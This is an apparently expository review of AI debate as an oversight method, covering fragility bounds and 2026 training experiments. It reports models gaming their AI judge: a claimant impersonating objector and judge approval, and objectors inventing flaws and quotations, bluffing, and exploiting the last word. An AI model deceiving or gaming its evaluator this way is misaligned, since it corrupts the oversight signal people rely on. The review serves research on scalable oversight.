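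The proof depends on fragility multiplying from one level to the next, so the measure has to be fractional. Ordinary block sensitivity counts only blocks that don't overlap. The drug example has two such blocks: the randomization and one pair of clinics. If each of the four subclaims rests on four more of the same kind, the 16 final questions contain five separate blocks, rather than the four that multiplying 2 × 2 would give. The fractional measure goes from 2.5 to exactly 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25. Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan (2013), in *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures*, found that earlier work had overlooked this difference. One published argument relied on a function of six inputs with a block sensitivity of 4, which grows by a factor of about 4.5 per level when the function is nested repeatedly.

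The bound counts the objector's queries together with the judge's, so it is compatible with the finding in *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen et al.) that a judge may need to read only a few bits. In that paper's model, all-powerful debaters do the searching, and their effort is not counted. Similarly, an objector that predicts human judgments accurately could run the 4,700 debates against copies of the claimant by itself and call in a person only when it finds an answer that people would reject. This would reduce the human time to minutes, but the AI systems would still have to do the search.

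### What it would take to do better

The bound applies to a particular tree with an agreed aggregator. A claimant that finds a less fragile argument for the same conclusion has less work to do. The bound therefore limits the work needed to check a given argument but doesn't determine how many arguments a claim has.

The final questions must also all be different. If a claim rests on 99 subclaims that all come down to the same question, one query settles it. Real arguments will often fall in between. For example, forty papers may rely on the same survey, so one judgment about the survey settles a large part of all forty. In such cases the number of queries needed can be far below ρ<sup>*d*</sup>.

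Li and colleagues most want to relax the assumption that human judgment is a black box. Relaxing the analogous assumption makes a large difference in classical complexity theory, where a single untrusted prover can convince a weak verifier of any true answer in PSPACE (the theorem IP = PSPACE). The verifier turns the problem's formula into a polynomial and tests it at random points. Applying this method to human judgment would require a formula for how people judge, and Li and colleagues find it implausible that anyone could supply one.

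A weaker assumption might be enough. The proof of the bound allows people's answers to change on any set of questions, but actual judgments have regularities. For example, someone who accepts a statistical test in one paper will usually accept it in a similar paper. A protocol that could rely on such regularities would not have to guard against every possible pattern of changes. Chen and colleagues studied an extreme case, in which all answers lie on a polynomial of low degree and only one query is needed.

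Li and colleagues also ask whether the objector could make use of being as capable as the claimant. Neither the lottery nor the bound accounts for what the objector knows about the subject. For example, an objector that can see at once that a lemma about prime numbers is correct has learned something about the thousands of steps that support it without asking about any of them.

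## Training experiments: what models do when these burdens are imposed

The guarantees for these protocols apply to players who play close to perfectly, and language models may not learn to play that well through training. In 2026, four teams ran relevant experiments. Guan and Hou trained models under the rules of prover-estimator debate. The other three teams used a much simpler game, in which the claimant answers a question, the objector criticizes the answer, and an AI model judges whether the answer is right.

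The simpler game has no decomposition, so it cannot test the defences against obfuscated arguments. It does impose a lopsided burden of proof, since the claimant must convince the judge, while the objector may say anything and faces no penalty for baseless objections.

### Prover-estimator debate with small models

Guan and Hou used QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about passages that often run to several thousand words. The main claim in each debate was that a particular option was correct. The claimant and the objector both started as Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a language model with about a billion parameters, and were then trained separately. Two much stronger commercial models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, replaced human judges at the end of each debate, using a majority vote over several checks.

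As the theory recommends, Guan and Hou updated the objector after every round of debates and the claimant only after every fifth. They trained the objector on its Brier score, the squared difference between the probability it gave a subclaim and the truth value of that subclaim (1 if true, 0 if false). Lower scores are better, and always answering 1/2 gives a score of 0.25.

Neither model learned much. The objector's score fluctuated without lasting improvement, and its accuracy stayed near 60%. The claimant's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed from the original model's. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better, and the larger one took four days to complete 120 rounds. In one transcript from the 3-billion version, the first subclaim did not represent the main claim, and the second had little to do with the first. The objector rated everything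 near 1/2, even though its prompt included the passage.

Guan and Hou blame a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and the way models learn, not small scale or a faulty implementation.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) proves that debaters can fail to learn a winning strategy even when a simple one exists. In one example, the claimant chooses between two answers and two arguments. The strong argument leads the judge to the right answer whatever the objector replies. With the weak argument, the claimant wins unless the objector contests its answer. The claimant starts with a random answer and argument, keeps them while it wins, and switches when it loses. If the objector contests every answer, the claimant loses 1.5 times on average before it finds the right combination. If the objector never contests, the claimant has a one-in-four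 chance of starting with the wrong answer and the weak argument. It then wins every round, so it never switches to the right answer. An objector that only minimizes its worst-case losses has no reason to contest, because it would lose every round against the strong argument anyway.

But Guan and Hou's experiment is weak evidence that anything of the kind happened. The claimant received at most 20 updates in 100 rounds and hardly changed, so its incentives had little effect on its behavior, good or bad. This is also hard to reconcile with their abstract, which says that the agents learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses.

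The objector's training also differed from the protocol: it learned directly from labels that the stronger models gave the subclaims, not from the debate's rewards. That should have made calibration easier to learn, but the objector did not improve. The more likely explanations are that the models were too weak for the passages or that the labels were too noisy. In either case, the result would be weak evidence about the incentives.

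Guan and Hou acknowledge most of the other problems. The models were small, the trees were shallow, nothing rewarded the claimant for coherent subclaims, and no test included an obfuscated argument. They say that the results do not refute prover-estimator debate. For future work, they propose first checking that the judging models give stable answers, then training the objector alone until it is well calibrated, and studying obfuscation last. These steps are mostly repairs to the implementation, which suggests that the implementation was at fault.

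### An objector with nothing to lose

In July 2026, a team from MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, reported training runs with the simpler game, which they call propose-critique-decide. One model, Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, played both debaters, and a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged. The questions were the harder ones from MATH, a standard set of competition problems. In the short version of the game, the claimant proposes a solution and the objector criticizes it. The long version adds a defence by the claimant and a second turn for the objector.

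The team compared debate with two other ways of training the claimant, one using the judge's verdicts without an objector and the other using the true answers. The claimant's accuracy rose under all three methods. With the Llama judge, debate ranked between the other two, as the team had hoped.

However, the judge's verdicts got worse. In the long version they worsened sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The objector had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, whether or not it had found a mistake. It had also learned to exploit speaking last, by agreeing in its first turn that the solution looked correct and then declaring it wrong in its final turn, when the claimant could no longer reply. The same habits appeared more slowly when the judge was as capable as the debaters.

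The objector's incentives explain this behaviour. If the solution is correct and the objector concedes, the judge accepts the solution and the objector earns nothing. If the objector instead invents a flaw that the judge believes one time in ten, it earns a tenth of a point on average. Under these rules, inventing a flaw is never worse than conceding.

The claimant improved even as the judge got worse. This is possible because the training method compares several attempts at the same question and reinforces those that earn more than average, so learning depends on how much more a correct solution earns than a wrong one. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones. A correct solution then earns 0.6 points more on average. If the objector's rhetoric lowers these rates to 20% and 5%, the difference is still 0.15 points, and the claimant can keep learning,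 though more slowly. If the judge rejects everything, all attempts earn the same and the claimant learns nothing about which solutions are correct.

The evidence from these runs is thin. The published curves come from a single random seed and one set of problems, and the team put more work into the prompts for debate than into those for the comparison without an objector. Each response was limited to 768 tokens, or roughly 600 words. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) suggest in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that this limit was meant to weaken a model that could already solve most of the problems.

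### Limiting what the objector can say

Kenton and colleagues used harder problems, similar to those on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both debaters, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was the judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The claimant began slightly below that level and soon passed it.

The judge gave eight separate verdicts on each debate. If six favoured the claimant, the claimant earned 0.75 and the objector 0.25. The researchers knew the true answers but used them only to measure the results, except in one comparison run that trained the claimant on them directly.

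Without an objector, the claimant soon learned to exploit the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. In one problem, nine letters arrive in order during the day, and a secretary always types the one on top of the pile. She has typed letter 8 by lunch, and the task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. The claimant assumed that letter 9 is always typed first after lunch, and answered 128. It then wrote fake remarks from the objector and the judge approving its reasoning, and the real judge accepted the answer.

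The right answer is 704. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 can take any of *k* + 1 places among them, or the secretary may already have typed it, which gives *k* + 2 possibilities. Summing over all 128 possible sets of remaining letters gives 704. An objector could have pointed this out in one sentence.

Such impersonation appeared in about 90% of the claimant's solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. During the same training run, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

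With an objector, the impersonation did not develop, and the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as at the start for much longer than without one. The claimant's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, against 72.6% without an objector and 77.3% with training on the true answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training without an objector and training on the true answers. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak. On a task with no known answers, nobody could tell when accuracy had started to fall, so nobody could stop the training in time.

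The gain of two percentage points is uncertain because it comes from only three runs without an objector, four debate runs with somewhat different settings, and one run on the true answers. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate's peak was higher, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent evidence. The runs differ much more clearly in how they developed after the peak.

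These results also depended on restricting the objector. With no length limit, it won nearly every debate by writing at length, which this judge tended to reward. Brown-Cohen and Kenton say that accuracy then collapsed during training, in a blog post with the same title as the paper. One would expect this if almost every solution loses, whether right or wrong.

The team therefore limited the objector's visible text to 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted points for exceeding the limit. Its hidden reasoning had no length limit. All three limits gave similar results, although at 150 words the objector became more aggressive and used more bold type. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably end with the debaters exploiting the judge without some restriction of this kind.

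A word limit reduces the objector's rhetoric but does not require it to prove anything. Some of its criticisms were still good. In one debate, the claimant had to minimize an expression in three positive numbers. It found a value that satisfied one necessary condition and assumed, without checking, that some choice of the numbers would give that value. The objector pointed out in under 100 words that none would, and the judge agreed. In other debates, the objector complained that a problem did not specify whether its numbers were real or complex. These complaints sometimes won a few of the eight votes but seldom a majority.

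A short limit could also exclude a true objection that takes longer to explain. Wrong solutions to competition problems often contain one decisive mistake that can be explained in a sentence or two, but errors in a large program or a long legal contract may need more space.

### Who speaks last

The judge's weakness and the order of speaking were connected. In a further experiment, Kenton and colleagues prevented the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited its response to fewer than 50 words. The judge could then hardly solve the problems itself and had to rely on the debaters. The objector took advantage of this and easily swayed the judge by bluffing. The objector invented quotations from the claimant's solution, accused the claimant of misreading the question, and wrote in capital letters.

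When the claimant could reply to the objection, accuracy with the weakened judge almost matched accuracy with the normal judge and no rebuttal, and the weakened judge went back to examining mathematical details. The claimant's rebuttals also used capital letters and accused the objector in turn. Early tests found no advantage from a rebuttal with the normal judge.

This fits the MATS runs, where the objector had the last word and used it to mislead. But a rebuttal both gives the judge more information and gives the last word to the claimant, who may misuse it too.

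Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied debate without changing the models. In July 2026, it published results for 28 questions of three kinds: programming problems, visual puzzles from a test called ARC-AGI-1, and proofs in Lean. Claude Sonnet 4.6, without hidden reasoning, played both debaters, and the weaker Qwen3.6-35B judged. Adding a rebuttal made the claimant's chosen solutions more accurate on the programming problems and puzzles. On the Lean proofs, the claimant won more often with a rebuttal, but its chosen proofs were less accurate.

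### Whether the objector has to be trained

Arcadia Alignment generated many attempts and selected the best instead of training the debaters. For each question, they produced 50 solutions, 50 criticisms of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each criticism, which cost about $500. The judge gave each resulting debate a probability that the solution was correct. The researchers imitated a well-trained objector by taking the most damaging of ten criticisms, and a well-trained claimant by taking whichever of up to 20 solutions scored best after facing such criticism. They could then strengthen either side separately and measure the effect on the accuracy of the chosen solutions.

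When the claimant simply chose whatever the judge liked best, accuracy on the programming problems fell. Adding an objector prevented this on both the programming problems and the Lean proofs. On the programming problems and puzzles, debate did better than giving the claimant an equal amount of extra thinking, so its benefit there did not come only from using more computation. Extra thinking did better than debate on the Lean proofs, however.

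Selecting the most damaging criticism, however, gave almost the same accuracy as using an ordinary one. On average, the claimant gained from facing an objector but not from facing a stronger one. This held for several combinations of debaters and judges, and for a second set of 30 randomly chosen questions. The researchers do not claim that strengthening the objector is useless, because their measurements were too noisy to detect a small benefit and the questions may have been too easy to need a stronger objector.

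One programming problem shows what the selection rewards. The task was to compute the average number of steps a random walker takes to visit every point of a star-shaped network, starting from the centre. The claimant proposed a formula that matched the one example in the question but was wrong in general. In an ordinary criticism, the critic tested the formula on the smallest star, which has two arms of length 1. The critic calculated that the true answer was 6, the same as the formula's, and found nothing wrong. The judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. In a stronger criticism, the critic tested the same star, calculated that the true answer was 4, and declared the formula refuted. The judge's estimate dropped to zero.

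In fact the answer is 5. The walker takes one step to reach the first arm and one to return. It then needs *E* more steps on average to reach the other arm. Half the time it goes there directly, and half the time it first spends two steps going to the first arm and back, so *E* = ½ × 1 + ½ × (2 + *E*), which gives *E* = 3 and a total of 5. The stronger criticism was right that the formula fails on this star, but its calculation was wrong, and the judge's belief in the false figure happened to help.

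In a follow-up comment, one of the researchers wrote that most of the gain from having many criticisms came from averaging the judge's verdicts over ordinary ones, which reduces noise. Picking out the most damaging criticism added very little, except on the programming problems with a rebuttal.

Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, say that it is essential to train the claimant and objector together. In their preliminary experiments, using an objector that did not learn alongside the claimant was no better than using none, or was worse.

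The two findings are compatible because training lets the claimant learn an opponent's habits over thousands of questions, while choosing the best of 10 or 20 solutions does not. In *RLAC*, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a program-writing model against an objector that proposes tests the program might fail. When they kept the objector fixed, the share of its tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% in three rounds of training, because the program-writing model had learned to avoid what the objector looked for. When the objector kept learning, the share stayed above 39%. In another task, writing short biographies, the model trained against a fixed objector avoided objections by saying less. Its biographies contained about 18 correct facts each, compared with about 22 when the objector kept learning.

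Arcadia Alignment's method was also less able than training would be to reveal tricks that work on every question, such as writing in capitals. Their result is a good reason to include a fixed objector in future comparisons, but it does not show that a fixed objector would withstand long training.

### Whether the objector has to be honest

The teams interpret the objector's dishonesty differently. Brown-Cohen and Kenton note that after training, a developer keeps only the claimant's first answer and discards the rest of the debate. The objector is there to provide an accurate training signal. They compare the objector to a highly motivated defence lawyer who argues the case regardless of guilt, and conclude that it "may lie" without the protocol having failed. They think the objector's advantage makes the game conservative, because the claimant has to present a solution that survives the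 strongest attack.

The MATS team agree that a protocol might be acceptable if it improves the claimant's answers while the objector becomes less honest. But they regard the spurious criticism as a flaw in the rules, because the objector always gains by making the judge reject the answer and because it speaks last. They suggest penalizing the objector heavily when the claimant can show that a criticism is spurious, or having both debaters make their closing statements simultaneously. They do not know whether these changes would produce a robust protocol or just expose subtler failures.

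Brown-Cohen and Kenton also caution that the objector in their experiments fell short of the ideal lawyer, because many of its arguments were superficial attempts to impress the judge. They add that limiting its text may have prevented substantive criticisms and let subtle mistakes go unnoticed. Another weakness of the comparison is that the objector invented quotations from a document when it faced the weakened judge, which a defence lawyer may not do even for a guilty client.

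Instructions alone did not make the objector honest. In one version of the prompt, Kenton and colleagues told it to confirm correct solutions and said that misleading the judge was a failure of its role. In another, they told it to present the strongest evidence against the solution. After training, the objector behaved the same way under both. When the researchers told the claimant to give wrong answers, the rewards taught it to ignore the instruction and solve the problems correctly, because correct solutions were easier to defend.

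Any remedy therefore has to change what the objector earns. Penalizing failed objections would do this, but it would also affect honest objectors. In the following example, a successful objection earns 1 point and a concession earns nothing.

| Objection | Chance that the judge accepts it | Average reward without a penalty | Average reward if failure costs 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseless | 10% | 0.10 | −0.35 |
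| True but hard to explain | 30% | 0.30 | −0.05 |
| True and easy to show | 80% | 0.80 | 0.70 |

The penalty deters baseless objections. It also deters an objector who has found a real mistake but can convince the judge only 30% of the time, because an objection is worth making only if its chance of success is more than one in three. The deduction for choosing the next subject in the OpenAI experiments had a similar drawback.

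The MATS team's version is narrower because it would penalize the objector only if the claimant showed the criticism to be spurious. This protects true objections that are hard to explain, but it also protects vague ones. If the objector says that a long solution probably contains a mistake somewhere, the claimant may have no way to refute it, and the objector receives no penalty. In prover-estimator debate, the objector loses points for an unreasonable doubt of this kind.

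Simultaneous closing statements would remove the advantage of replying to an opponent who can no longer answer. The objector could still save a baseless accusation for its closing statement, so the rules would probably need to ban new points there.

Wu and colleagues' method places the heaviest burden on the objector. The objector must name one specific defect, such as a false statement in a biography or an input on which a program fails, and an external checker tests only that. If the checker confirms the defect, the objector earns 1 and the writer 0; otherwise the scores are reversed. The stakes are much the same in DeepMind's game, where a failed objection also earns nothing. The important difference is the checker, which runs a program or looks up a fact and so is unaffected by bold type and capital letters.

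This worked well on the tasks they tried. With the model Qwen3-8B, the share of correct facts in eight-sentence biographies rose from 65% to 89%. A method that checked every fact reached 87% and needed almost six times as many checks. But the method depends on the checker. When Wu and colleagues replaced the checker's results with random ones in a test with a smaller model, the biographies became slightly less accurate than before training. The method also requires the objector to locate the error, as in recursive debate, so it offers no protection against obfuscated arguments. And if a reliable checker exists for every possible objection, there is much less reason to use debate.

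One could also reward the objector for leading the judge to the truth. Kenton and colleagues tried this using the true answers, which would not be available in a real application. The objector could learn to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge changed its verdict too rarely.

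The judge can also do part of this work. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026), which involved no training, tested five pairings of models on programming problems and puzzles. Debate improved the judge's verdicts by 7 to 16 points in three pairings and made no difference in the other two. It helped when the objector was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated the objection as a claim to verify. Judges that merely summarized the objection as if it were testimony did not improve. According to a companion post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the improvement came mostly from judges no longer accepting wrong answers. In the MATS runs, the judge made the opposite error and rejected correct answers.

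How much the judge's errors matter is disputed. Arcadia Alignment note that the claimant can improve as long as the verdicts are informative on average, even if many are wrong. Lechner and colleagues, however, prove that in some learning problems each wrong verdict can cause many wrong answers, in proportion to the problem's difficulty. They construct a case in which two opposed debaters answer half the questions wrongly, while two that cooperate make at most one mistake. They recommend studying cooperative training, although their result concerns worst cases and they trained no models.

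DeepMind's own reasons for using debate raise another objection to its position. Brown-Cohen and Kenton worry that if training accidentally rewards a model for cheating on one task, the model may become more willing to cheat in general. In their experiments, the same model played both roles, so training that rewarded the objector for fabricating quotations also changed the model that developers would keep. Discarding the objector's text does not undo that change. It is unknown whether the dishonesty spreads to the claimant's answers, because Kenton and colleagues measured accuracy and the judge's reliability but left effects on deception for future work. They mention that a developer could train two separate models instead, which would take twice the memory.
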